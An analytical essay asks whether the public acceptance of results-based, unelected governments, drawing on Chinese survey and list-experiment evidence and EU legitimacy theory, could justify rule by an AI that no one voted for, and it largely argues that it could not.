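# Can Good Results Replace Democratic Authorization? Evidence from Results-Based Regimes and Its Bearing on Rule by AI

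## The claim that results can replace elections, and its terms

Democratic governments claim the right to rule because citizens elected them. Some governments that face no open electoral competition, or keep it within narrow limits, base their claim on results such as growth, public order, housing, hospitals and railways. Political scientists call this claim, and the public's acceptance of it, performance legitimacy. It competes with democratic authorization, in which citizens grant power to a decision-maker, either directly by vote or through people they elected.

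If millions of people accept unelected rulers because those rulers deliver results, the public might also support government by a capable enough AI that no one voted for. Reaching that conclusion takes several steps, which words such as "support" and "legitimacy" tend to obscure.

The question became more practical during 2026 as AI systems grew more capable. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes how governments can use AI to simulate the effects of rival policies, tailor measures to different groups and adjust a rule as evidence about it comes in. Engel thinks governments are unlikely to fully automate rulemaking, but they now have a real choice about how much to hand over to AI.

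### Input, output and throughput legitimacy

The usual vocabulary for this claim comes from research on the European Union, whose institutions hold real power at some distance from voters. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Scharpf (2003) argues that people who believe their government is legitimate feel obliged to comply with a policy even when it hurts their interests and they could easily evade it. Without such beliefs, Scharpf argues, a government either gets little done or has to turn a liberal state into a police state.

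Scharpf finds two modern sources for these beliefs and describes each with a phrase from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy, or government "by the people", comes from citizens' participation in choosing rulers and policies. Output legitimacy, or government "for the people", comes from solving problems effectively in the interest of the governed.

The two terms reflect different worries. Writers in the input tradition, who follow Jean-Jacques Rousseau, identify the common good with what the people will. That only works if voters form a community whose members accept majority rule, and if they look beyond their private interests. Scharpf thinks election campaigns do little to encourage that. Writers in the output tradition, from Aristotle and Montesquieu to the American Federalist Papers, fear a tyrannical majority as much as a corrupt ruler. They favour courts, central banks and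 regulators that a passing majority cannot control. These safeguards also make it harder for a government to solve problems, because more bodies can block it.

Scharpf treats input and output legitimacy as parts of democratic legitimacy, and denies that strength in one can fully make up for weakness in the other. All the democracies he considers rely on elections to keep rulers working for the common interest, and their independent agencies generally operate under laws that elected politicians can change. Citing output legitimacy to justify an unelected ruler who performs well, whether human or AI, stretches the term well beyond the democratic setting for which Scharpf developed it.

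*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) added the term "throughput legitimacy" for what happens in the "black box" between input and output. This legitimacy depends on how open and fair the process is and whether officials have to answer for what they do. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt 2019) gives five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. A policy's success does not always match the quality of the process, since a slow and badly run procedure sometimes produces a policy that works and an efficient one sometimes produces a policy that fails.

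Schmidt accepts trade-offs between input and output more readily than Scharpf does. Good policy may make up for weak participation, and extensive participation may legitimate a policy that does not work. But even the best procedure cannot compensate for bad results or minimal participation, and a corrupt or biased one can discredit both the results and the participation. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed its work on enlarging the Union. If Schmidt is right, publishing an AI system's reasoning and auditing its decisions would be worth doing but would not replace a vote.

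She also assumes that the public has already come to accept a governing body's authority when her terms are applied to what it does. She thinks the EU gained this acceptance slowly, in one policy area after another. An AI put in charge tomorrow would have no such history.

Engel reports a laboratory experiment on whether people want a say for its own sake or for what it gets them. Participants, mostly students, earned a fixed income through a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which went to charitable recipients from a list of ten organisations. A random draw picked the recipient by default, but participants could pay part of their earnings to move to a regime in which their votes influenced the choice. The more influence a regime gave them, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. Most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would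 vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they were buying influence mainly to get the money where they wanted it, rather than for the sake of having a say.

This finding gives some support to the view that results are what count. The support is weaker than it first seems, because the participants decided for themselves what a good result was, and the alternative to voting was a lottery, not a competent official or machine that would choose well for them.

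### Specific and diffuse support

Scharpf and Schmidt classify the reasons people might accept a government. The American political scientist David Easton classified the kinds of support people give it, first in the 1960s and again in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is approval of what a government is currently doing, and it falls when results worsen. Diffuse support is attachment to the political system itself, and it survives bad results. Easton compared it to a reservoir of goodwill that a system can draw on in hard times.

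If a regime's performance legitimacy rests only on specific support, a long recession could take that support away. The regime would be less vulnerable if years of good results had slowly built diffuse support.

Attitudes may not divide neatly into specific and diffuse support. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, tested the idea on a panel of Germans surveyed 29 times between October 2016 and October 2024. They used eight measures, from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. The specific measures swung more than the diffuse ones, as Easton would expect. But all eight fitted a single scale of more or less support, and a change in almost any one tended to predict later changes in the others, in both directions. Menzner and Schweizer found little sign that past satisfaction protects people's deeper attachments when their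 satisfaction drops.

Germany is an established democracy with an unusual history, so the pattern may not hold in China or Singapore. Still, the study gives reason for caution. High approval in a survey does not show how much support would last through a decade of poor results, and disappointment with those results may weaken support for the political system itself.

### One interest-rate decision under five terms

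Suppose a central bank raises its interest rate to bring inflation down. The people who decide are technocrats, officials who hold power because of their expertise, not because they were elected. Each of the five terms describes something different about their decision.

| Term | What it picks out in the decision |
|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | Voters chose the parliament that passed the central bank law, though nobody voted on the rate. |
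| Output legitimacy | Inflation falls and the public is better off for it. |
| Throughput legitimacy | The bank follows its rules, publishes its reasons and answers questions about them. |
| Specific support | A saver approves of the rise, and would stop approving if prices kept climbing. |
| Diffuse support | A borrower thinks the rise was a mistake and still wants the bank to go on setting rates. |

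Central banks (the first row of the table) are the favourite example of people who think experts can rule without elections. Scharpf points out that in a national system, a law sets the bank's purposes and the means it may use. If the bank's policies clash for long enough with what a majority strongly wants, parliament can reverse them or end the bank's independence by ordinary legislation. The European Central Bank is further from voters because its mandate to keep prices stable is in a treaty, which member states can amend only if every national parliament ratifies the change. But elected governments negotiated that mandate, so voters still have a weak, indirect influence over the bank.

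### Satisfaction, belief and obedience

Discussions of performance legitimacy often conflate satisfaction with results, belief in a right to rule, and obedience from fear or for lack of an alternative. These can look the same from the outside. For example, three people might pay the same city tax for different reasons. Ana pays gladly because she likes the tram line it funds. Boris pays because he thinks the city council has the right to levy taxes. Carla pays because the council fines people who don't, and she cannot afford to move away. The council's accounts show three identical payments. But Ana would lose her reason to pay if the tram broke down for a year, and Carla would lose hers if the fines stopped, while Boris would still have his in either case.

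Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that accepting an institution's authority means having a "content-independent" reason to comply, one that holds whether or not one approves of the particular rule. A club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason even for the rules she finds silly. Buchanan and Keohane expect this kind of support to be more stable than support from self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats are not always credible. By the same test, a person who looks at each of an AI system's decisions, likes them and goes along with them is showing satisfaction. We can see whether that person grants the system any authority only when it decides something the person dislikes.

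Legitimacy is hard to measure separately from acceptance. Weil and Hänggli Fricker (2023), in *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy*, warn that people may accept a decision out of habit or because they have weighed the rewards and punishments, and that neither amounts to legitimacy. Yet their questionnaire uses willingness to accept a decision as one indicator of legitimacy. They also give a good reason why results alone are not enough. Almost every public decision leaves some people with an outcome they opposed, and those people need a different reason to accept it.

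Buchanan and Keohane distinguish sociological legitimacy, which an institution has when people widely believe it has the right to rule, from normative legitimacy, which it has when it actually has that right, whatever people believe. The German sociologist Max Weber based his account of legitimacy on belief alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Philosophers still dispute whether belief or good results can create the right to rule.

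### How much power the AI holds

"Rule by AI" can mean very different arrangements, and people might welcome one and reject another. The interest rate again serves as the example.

- An AI advises when it forecasts inflation or recommends a rate and officials then make up their own minds. Engel mentions a modest existing case, the software with which tax authorities pick out suspicious returns for audit.
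- An AI decides under human sign-off when it sets the rate and the decision takes effect once an official approves it.
- An AI itself holds the power when its rate takes effect without anyone's approval and no official can overrule it in the ordinary course of business.

In the middle arrangement, an official who has the time and knowledge to refuse is still making the decision. If the official approves everything within a minute, the AI is the real decision-maker, even though a human's name is on the document. Laws and organisation charts will not always show which of these is happening.

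The stakes matter as well as the arrangement. Engel notes that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago, and hardly anyone worries about their legitimacy. Scharpf's account suggests that this is because the need for justification grows with the interests at risk. A policy that cuts into life, liberty or property needs a stronger case than one that leaves almost everybody better off. So the public's lack of concern about an AI that times traffic signals or helps an official draft a forecast is weak evidence about an AI that sets taxes.

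### The inference in five steps

The argument from today's results-based governments to AI needs all of the following claims.

1. The reported support is real. People who tell an interviewer that they back their government mean it, and are not hiding another opinion out of fear or social pressure.
2. Results produce it. Growth, order and services cause the support, and it would not be there anyway because of propaganda, national pride or long habit.
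3. Results would be enough without other props. The support would last even if the regime did without whatever else holds it up, such as limited elections, an ideology, favours for potential opponents and the police.
4. What holds for human rulers holds for AI. People would give an AI system the same credit for good results that they give a human government, and would forgive its failures about as readily.
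5. Acceptance shows that authorization is dispensable. If people accept a ruler who delivers, then nobody needs to have granted that ruler power.

Evidence for one step often has no bearing on the next. A survey method that removed all fear from the interview could settle step 1 but leave step 2 open, since sincere support may come from patriotism. Step 5 differs in kind from the others. History can test it if it means only that a government can last without authorization. But if it means that such a government has a right to rule, it is a claim about normative rather than sociological legitimacy, which no survey can establish.

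Most of the evidence on the first three steps comes from China, Singapore and the European Union. China is the largest country whose rulers face no competitive national election, and its government bases its claim to rule heavily on decades of growth. Singapore has had the same governing party since 1959, but opposition parties contest its regular elections, so voters can show their displeasure when results disappoint them. The European Union provides a contrast because its unelected bodies make decisions for citizens of democracies, and because it went through the euro crisis, in which Scharpf (2012) saw a failure of output legitimacy.

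## Surveys of support for the Chinese government, and how far they can be believed

In opinion surveys, people in China report very high support for their government, usually around 90 percent for the national leadership. Step 1 of the argument depends on those answers being sincere. Estimates of the share of respondents who hide a different opinion range from 4 percent to nearly 30 percent, partly because researchers asked the question in different ways.

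### What people tell interviewers

The longest independent series of surveys comes from Harvard's Ash Center. Its 2020 report on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel), covers eight rounds between 2003 and 2016, with more than 31,000 face-to-face interviews in cities and villages. A Chinese polling company did the interviews because China bars foreign firms from surveying people directly, according to the Harvard Gazette. Respondents rated four levels of government from 1, "very dissatisfied", to 4, "very satisfied". The table gives the percentage who chose 3 or 4 in selected years.

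| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 61.5 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

In 2016, 62 percent of respondents were fairly satisfied with the central government and 32 percent were very satisfied. People were much more critical of local officials, the reverse of the United States, where local leaders tend to be more popular than national ones. In 2003 about half of respondents were dissatisfied with their township government, and half thought local officials were beholden to the wealthy. So people in China will criticise officials to a stranger in person, at least when the officials are minor ones. They may rate the central government higher because they actually prefer it, or because they are more careful about what they say of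 it.

Other surveys give similar figures. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) cites the 2018 World Values Survey, in which 94.6 percent of Chinese respondents had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government. In the 2015 Asian Barometer, 86.7 percent had that much trust in the national government and 63.7 percent in local government.

The newest comparable figure comes from Edelman (2026), a public relations firm that surveys trust in 28 countries every year. In October and November 2025, 86 percent of the 1,200 people it surveyed online in mainland China said they trusted the government to do what is right. That was 3 points more than a year earlier, which is within the margin of error. Only Saudi Arabia scored higher. The average across the 28 countries was 53 percent, and the United States scored 39 percent.

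The answers Edelman got in China were not all positive. The share of respondents who expected the next generation to be better off fell by 13 points in a year, to 56 percent. But Edelman left out several questions in China as too politically sensitive, to avoid putting its respondents or itself in breach of local law. It did not ask people there how competent or how ethical their government is.

In the Democracy Perception Index 2026, respondents in China were the most positive of any country about their nation's direction, according to Democracy Without Borders. Belarus came fifth, which is a reason to wonder how much the ranking reflects caution rather than contentment.

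### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misstating one's opinion in public out of fear or social pressure. He wanted to explain why the Soviet Union, which had looked secure, collapsed so quickly.

Suppose five people work in an office and all privately dislike the government. The boldest criticises it whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak up once two people have done so, the fourth once three have, and the fifth once four have. At first only the boldest speaks, and a pollster finds 80 percent support. Then the second person becomes slightly braver and is willing to speak once one other person has. She speaks up, which makes two critics, so the third joins in, then the fourth, then the fifth. Measured support has fallen from 80 percent to zero, although nobody's private opinion of the government has changed.

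Writing about China, Jiang and Yang (2015) argue in *Lying or Believing?* that a regime whose popularity depends on intimidation is fragile and could fall if people learned how many others were unhappy. A regime with genuine support can survive even serious shocks. A pollster who asks people directly would find the same high approval in both cases.

Factors other than fear might also distort the answers. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex 2025) cites a warning by the economist Yasheng Huang that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey as an exam and try to guess the standard answer. This would not be surprising, since students in China take tests on party ideology. Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents cannot be sure that they are safe when a stranger asks what they think of the party. Truex and a colleague estimate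 that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing what they think of the regime, based on how often people choose "don't know" or refuse to answer.

The political scientist Wenfang Tang thinks the argument from fear fits the Mao era better than today's China. In *The "Surprise" of Authoritarian Resilience in China* (American Affairs), Tang cites research showing that Chinese internet users criticise the government harshly so long as they do not call for organised action. Tang also describes six polls of city residents that a government think tank ran between 1987 and 1989, in which respondents reported fast-rising anger about inflation, unemployment and government inefficiency. Early in 1989 Yang Guansan, who directed the polls, warned the party leader Zhao Ziyang that the cities might erupt. Mass protests began that April. After the crackdown the authorities found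 Yang guilty of instigating the unrest and jailed him.

This episode gives reasons both to trust the surveys and to doubt them. Chinese citizens told official pollsters that they were unhappy months before they protested in the streets. But the man who recorded their answers went to prison for it, and people who remember that have some reason to be careful about what they say in surveys.

### How a list experiment works

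A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without any respondent revealing a personal answer. It takes four steps.

1. Researchers split their respondents at random into two groups.
2. The control group reads three harmless statements. Each person reports how many of them he or she agrees with, but not which ones.
3. The treatment group reads the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the national leadership", and also reports only a number.
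4. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

Suppose the control group agrees with 1.50 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.15. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.65 must then come from the sensitive statement, so about 65 percent of people agree with it.

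This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.85, the standard error of the difference is √(0.85²/1,000 + 0.85²/1,000) = 0.038. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 7 points either way. If the same 2,000 people had answered a direct yes-or-no question, the margin would have been about 2 points.

Researchers have to choose the harmless items carefully, because a respondent who agrees with all four statements must answer "four", which reveals agreement with the sensitive one. They therefore look for a set of items that few people would entirely accept or entirely reject. Nicholson and Huang asked respondents how many of these groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Hardly anyone trusts both drug users and the police.

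### What list experiments have found in China

Tang put the first list experiment on political trust in China into the World Values Survey of 2012–13, with face-to-face interviews and a nationally representative sample. Asked directly, 92 percent trusted the central government, and the list gave 88 percent, a gap of 4 points. (In the *American Affairs* article Tang puts the share who hide their unhappiness at 8 to 10 percent.)

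Later online surveys found much larger gaps. Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) estimated that the share of people who distrust national leaders is 28 percentage points higher than the share who admit it, and Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) estimated a 25-point gap for confidence in the central government.

Nicholson and Huang, whose results fall between those of the other studies, surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, just after China removed the two-term limit on its presidency. Trust in the central government was 90.4 percent when people were asked directly and 76.7 percent in a list experiment. For local government, the figures were 72.3 and 67 percent. Trust in the central government was higher by either method, but people also exaggerated it more. Nicholson and Huang conclude that people both trust and fear the central government more than local government.

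Nicholson and Huang also asked about the term limit itself. Among those who took a side, about 60 percent said they supported removing it, but the list estimate was only 37 percent. The margin of error is wide enough that a bare majority might have been in favour. Still, the result suggests that respondents distinguished between the central government and its policies, and Nicholson and Huang take this as a sign that the trust figures are meaningful.

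Truex singles out Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), who reported more concealment than most. A market research firm ran two online surveys for them, in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 different people and quotas to match the Chinese census. Asked directly in June, 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping, 91 percent that the government worked for the people, and 86 percent that China's system of government was best. The estimates from the lists were lower, at 65 to 70 percent for Xi, about 65 percent for the government and just over 50 percent for the system. They put the average overstatement at 28.5 points in the paper's introduction and 25.5 points in its conclusion.

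In the same surveys, 64 percent of respondents in June said they would not join a protest against the government. Asked directly why, 92 percent of this group cited support for the government's policies and 8 percent cited fear. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents stayed away from protests out of fear. The two fear figures are not quite comparable, because the 8 percent is a share of those who would not protest, or about 5 percent of all respondents. The direct question also made people choose between fear and support, when they could easily feel both.

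*The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large list experiment that used face-to-face interviews and a national sample, but asked about county or district officials. In 2015, 12,156 people said how many groups on a list they trusted. Everyone's list included doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and the treatment group's also included the officials. An estimated 23.4 percent trusted the officials. In a separate national survey that asked directly in 2014, 37.8 percent said they did.

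| Study | Interviews | Support for | By list | Gap from direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Face to face, 2012–13 | Central government | 88% | 4 points |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | National leaders | 62% | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | Central government | 66% | 25 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Central government | 77% | 14 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Local government | 67% | 5 points |
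| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, 2020 | Xi Jinping | 65–70% | Nearly 30 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, 2020 | System of government | Just over 50% | About 35 points |
| Li and colleagues | Face to face, 2015 | County officials | 23% | 14 points |

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) pooled list experiments from many authoritarian countries and found that people overstated their support for the regime by 14 points on average. In Russia in 2015, Timothy Frye and three colleagues found a gap of only about 7 points between stated and estimated support for Vladimir Putin. The highest estimates of concealment in China are about twice the 14-point average and several times the Russian figure.

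### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the difference probably comes from who answered. Online panels in China lean towards the young, the urban and the educated. *China from the Ground Up*, a series of online surveys by the China Data Lab at the University of California, San Diego, carries a warning that its results cover only online, urban users and may be biased towards answers the regime prefers. Li and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that richer and better-educated people are more likely to give a false answer, while poorer and less educated people are more likely to give none. If so, an online panel would contain more people who are likely to answer falsely. But the 2020 surveys used quotas for age and income and still found a large gap, so the makeup of the panels cannot explain all of the difference.

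Tang's low figure has problems of its own, all of which would lead Tang to find too little concealment. Some of the harmless statements in that experiment concerned facts that an outsider could check, such as "I attend a sports match once a week", and people who suspect that someone can work out the rest of their answers have less reason to trust the list. Too many people also agreed with every statement or with none. Interviewers in face-to-face surveys have reported that respondents count the items off on their fingers, in full view. The political climate may also have tightened between 2012 and 2020, in which case both the low and the high figures could be right for their time.

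Other errors push the estimates the opposite way. Some people click through an online survey and pick numbers at random. Their answers average 1.5 on a three-item list and 2.0 on a four-item list, and the difference of 0.5 looks like 50 percent agreement with the sensitive statement, whatever it is. Random clicking therefore pulls high estimates down and low estimates up, which is the pattern in the 2020 surveys, where support fell and fear rose.

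Careless answering may well explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. If a fifth of respondents answered at random, true support of 90 percent would appear as 82 percent. For it to appear as 67 percent, more than half of them would have to answer at random. For the question about the system of government, nearly all of them would have to. The researchers also excluded the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and found much the same results when they removed inattentive ones.

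The Russian team raised a more troubling criticism. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their experiments between 2020 and 2022 and reported in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) that the gap for Putin had grown to as much as 23 points on their original lists. It looked as though Russians had become more afraid. To check, they ran the same kind of experiment about figures whom Russians have little reason to lie about. In 2021, 56 percent of respondents said they supported Fidel Castro, while the list estimate was 34 percent. For the late Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the figures were 61 and 39 percent.

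Fear of the secret police is unlikely to explain a 22-point overstatement of support for Castro. Frye and colleagues blame "artificial deflation", in which respondents undercount more on a list of four items than on a list of three, which would make the method underestimate support for anyone. They conclude that Putin is probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggest, though they cannot be sure.

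In 2022 they also tried lists of statements instead of names, the format used in the 2020 Chinese surveys. The undercount was larger, with Putin's figure falling from 84 to 55 percent and Castro's from 54 to 23 percent. Castro's 31-point drop is slightly more than the average overstatement in China, and the main text of the Chinese study describes no placebo test of this kind.

This seriously weakens the claim that nearly 30 percent of Chinese respondents are hiding their views, but does not refute it. The Russian interviews were face to face, and another group's online experiment on Putin had the opposite error, an inflated estimate. Undercounting also lowers every estimate, so it cannot explain why the share of Chinese respondents deterred by fear rose when researchers used a list. Random answers and the different wording may explain part of that rise, but the rest looks like real fear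 that people would not admit to when asked directly.

### Evidence from reaction times and a purge

Some researchers have tried to get around deliberate lying by measuring how fast people react. In an implicit-association test, respondents sort words as quickly as they can, and the researcher checks whether they are quicker to pair "government" with good words or with bad ones. Huang, Intawan and Nicholson (2022) found that trust measured this way was close to the trust people reported openly. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, relies on this result to defend the surveys and also cites Lei and Lu (2017), who told some respondents that the Communist Party was sponsoring their survey. Those respondents were no more likely to refuse questions or to profess trust than people who heard nothing about the party.

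Both results are evidence that respondents are sincere, but both have other possible explanations. Someone who has learned over a lifetime that praising the government is safe may quickly pair the government with good words. People who already assume that the party can see their answers would not change those answers on hearing that the party had paid for the questionnaire.

On 25 September 2006, when a large national survey happened to be under way, national television announced the fall of Chen Liangyu, the popular party secretary of Shanghai, on corruption charges that many people attributed to a power struggle. The survey's interviewers had already spoken to 119 people in Shanghai, and they spoke to another 281 after the announcement. Jiang and Yang compared the two groups, using the change in 11 other provinces over the same weeks to allow for anything that affected the whole country.

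After the purge was announced, people in Shanghai agreed more readily with statements such as "Following the government can never be wrong", and expressed support rose by about 0.35 standard deviations. On questions whose political meaning was less obvious, the same people said they were less happy, and more of them thought that courts always side with the government on major cases. Jiang and Yang combined these answers into a measure of actual support, which fell by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. In the weeks after the purge, people also gave more loyal answers to older interviewers, whom they could more easily mistake for officials.

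The sample is small, and "actual support" is a loose name for an index that includes happiness. People may have been sad to lose a capable local leader, but it is difficult to see why sincere respondents would become unhappier, more cynical about the courts and more obedient to the government in the same week. The study does not estimate how many people falsify their views in normal times. It does show that pressure can increase loyal answers, so a rise in measured support does not always mean that real support has risen.

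### Who overstates, and why that matters for the causes of support

Li and colleagues show that some groups exaggerate their support more than others, which can distort comparisons between them. If everyone exaggerated equally, surveys would overstate the level of support, but these comparisons would still hold. Suppose a new pension does nothing for trust in officials, but recipients feel they ought to sound grateful. A researcher who asks directly will find that recipients report more trust than other people, and will wrongly conclude that pensions increase support.

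They tested this with health insurance, pension insurance and a pension scheme for rural residents. In the surveys that asked directly, people who had these benefits reported more trust in county officials. In the list experiment the relationship disappeared, and for health insurance it was slightly negative, though not statistically significant. This affects step 2 as well as step 1, because much of the evidence that results produce support in China consists of correlations of this kind.

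There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. The list and the direct question came from different surveys in different years, and the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10, on which Li and colleagues counted 6 or more as trust. List estimates are also noisy, and a pension could raise trust in Beijing, which gets the credit for it, without raising trust in the county government. Following the same people over time is a partial remedy. When Li and colleagues did this, the direct questions gave results closer to those of the list. If a person exaggerates by the same amount in every interview, the exaggeration doesn't affect the measured change between interviews. Studies that track people or compare them before and after an event therefore deserve more confidence than a one-time survey.

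### How much support is left, and for what

Even the lowest list estimates put support for the central leadership a little above 60 percent. If the lists undercount, true support is higher. If some people are too frightened to answer honestly even on a list, it is lower, and the figures from the 2020 surveys were presented as an upper limit for that reason. On this evidence, a majority probably supports the leadership, though not the 90 percent or more found in direct surveys. Truex similarly concludes that the party has broad support but nothing near unanimity.

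It is less certain that a majority supports the system itself. The 2020 list estimate was barely over half, and Truex reports a study by Jee and Zhang in which about 42 percent of respondents opposed the present authoritarian system. Around half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy, so people who oppose the system don't necessarily want elections. County officials may not have majority support. Truex has never seen a survey that sampled Tibetans and Uyghurs adequately, so these figures are little guide to their views.

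Hickel points out that support of 62 to 77 percent would still be far above the level in most democracies. In the latest World Values Survey, only 33 percent of Americans and 31 percent of the French trusted their national government. The comparison is less telling than it looks, because an American who distrusts the government may only dislike the party in office (low "specific support", in Easton's terms) and can vote for someone else while remaining attached to the constitution ("diffuse support"). In China one party has governed throughout, and a question about "the central government" does not separate approval of its current work from attachment to the system.

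People may also mean something different by trust when they have no way to withdraw it. Lianjiang Li's *Political Trust in China* (2025) takes the survey answers seriously but describes the trust in them as a "power-accommodating and nonbinding hope". Citizens who can vote a government out can enforce what they expect of it, but a villager with a corrupt county chief can only hope that Beijing will step in. Because only the central government could help her, she may truthfully tell an interviewer that she trusts it without ever having considered whether it has a right to rule.

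## What happens to support in China when results worsen

If results produce the support that people in China report, that support should fall when results worsen. Step 2 of the argument depends on this. Researchers have tested it using smog, lost exports and corruption scandals, which hit some places or days harder than others. The economic slowdown since 2020 is a bigger test, but its effect is harder to interpret because it hit the whole country.

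### Why satisfied people might trust the government anyway

Surveys often find that people who are happy with the economy or the health service also trust the government more. This doesn't prove that good services increase trust, because people who already support the party may rate its hospitals more favorably. Temperament could also explain both answers. Birney (2017), in *Beyond Performance Legitimacy*, gives the example of people who overstate anything positive. They will say they have freedom of speech and trust the government, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the first belief caused the second.

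Researchers can partly address this problem by asking people about facts instead of feelings. Duckett and Munro (2021), in *Authoritarian Regime Legitimacy and Health Care Provision*, used a national survey from the winter of 2012–13 to compare people with and without public health insurance, which the government had extended to almost everyone over the previous decade. Insured people trusted the central government more, but they were no more likely to trust local government or to agree that China's form of government is the best for the country.

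Insurance coverage was only weakly associated with trust in the central government. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 13 percent higher odds of a more trusting answer, and generous schemes were not clearly associated with more trust than basic ones. Since 89 percent of respondents had public insurance, the few without it may also have been unusual in other ways. Satisfaction with the health system was associated with trust in local government, but Duckett and Munro accept that the trust may have caused the satisfaction. Trust in the mainstream media, which the state censors, was much more strongly associated with trust in local government than any health care measure was.

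Duckett and Munro also describe a 2016 study of 49 Chinese cities by Bruce Dickson, Pierre Landry, Mingming Shen and Jie Yan. Where local governments spent more on education, health and welfare, residents expressed more support for both local and central government. But residents of richer cities supported the central government less, and a city's wealth made no difference to support for local government. This suggests that public services win more support than wealth does, although cities that spend more may differ in other ways that raise support. Residents' answers may also not have been candid, since in the list experiment by Li and colleagues, the link between welfare benefits and trust in county officials disappeared once people could answer privately.

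Zhai (2023), in *Looking forward and looking backward*, found that people's views of the national economy affect their support for the regime more than their views of their own household's finances do. People know their own income firsthand, but they learn about the national economy largely from the news and official figures, which a government can manipulate.

### Smog

A stronger test needs a change in results that public opinion could not have caused. If the change affects people almost at random, researchers call it a natural experiment.

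Air pollution in Beijing varies from day to day, so surveys can show whether support for the government changes with it. For *Pollution Lowers Support for China's Regime* (2018), Alkon and Wang surveyed the city's residents daily for eight weeks in 2015. When the air was dirtier, people were less satisfied with both the central and local governments and wanted more oversight of government. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Air pollution and political trust in local government*, put the effect at a drop of 0.065 units in satisfaction with local government for each one-unit rise in the air quality index.

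The survey overlapped with an official clean-up for a military parade that September. Officials shut down or restricted 12,255 boilers, factories and cement-mixing stations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 'military parade blue' skies, pollution returns to Beijing* (2015). The sky stayed blue for two weeks, and the smog returned less than 24 hours after the parade. Alkon and Wang found that the clean-up improved people's opinion of the government. The parade may also have improved it by stirring patriotic feeling, so the ordinary smoggy days are clearer evidence that opinion changes with the day's air and is therefore specific support.

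Yao and colleagues looked for a more lasting effect across the whole country. They compared each person's answers over time in a survey that followed 33,600 adults between 2012 and 2018. For chance variation in pollution, they used thermal inversions, in which a layer of warm air sits above cooler air and traps pollution near the ground. Inversions make the air worse for reasons unrelated to how well a county is governed.

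An increase of one microgram of fine particles per cubic metre lowered trust in local government by 4.1 percent of a standard deviation. Yao and colleagues estimate that meeting China's air standard would raise average trust in local government by 21 percent. Pollution had no such effect on trust in parents, doctors or Americans, so it did not make people more suspicious in general. It also worsened their health, raised their medical bills and lowered their rating of the local government's work.

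This complicates the idea that growth buys support. Yao and colleagues write trust, S, as a function of income, Y, and pollution, P, where pollution itself depends on income. The effect of growth on trust then has two parts:

∂S/∂Y = ∂f/∂Y + (∂f/∂P)(∂P/∂Y)

Growth raises trust because people like being richer, but it also brings pollution, which reduces trust. Whether growth raises trust overall depends on which effect is larger, and that can change as a country develops.

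### Lost exports and strikes

China's exports grew by about 18 percent a year between 1992 and 2008, but manufacturing exports grew by only 3.6 percent a year between 2013 and 2015. Campante, Chor and Li (2019), in *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown*, studied how this slowdown affected prefectures, the administrative level below the province.

They predicted each prefecture's export losses from what it had been exporting beforehand and from how trade in those products changed in the rest of the world. They did not simply compare actual losses, because bad local government might cause both lost exports and unrest. Suppose world trade in furniture falls by 10 percent while trade in phone parts grows by 2 percent. A prefecture whose exports are 80 percent furniture and 20 percent phone parts has a predicted change of (0.8 × −10) + (0.2 × 2) = −7.6 percent. With the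 shares reversed, the prediction is −0.4 percent, and local officials did not cause the difference.

Prefectures with worse losses had more strikes, mainly over unpaid wages. The strike records came from China Labour Bulletin, a non-governmental group. In the 2019 version of the paper, a shock one standard deviation larger led to 0.27 more strikes per million workers, compared with a median of 0.96. In the version published in 2023, the increase was 16 percent of the median, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*.

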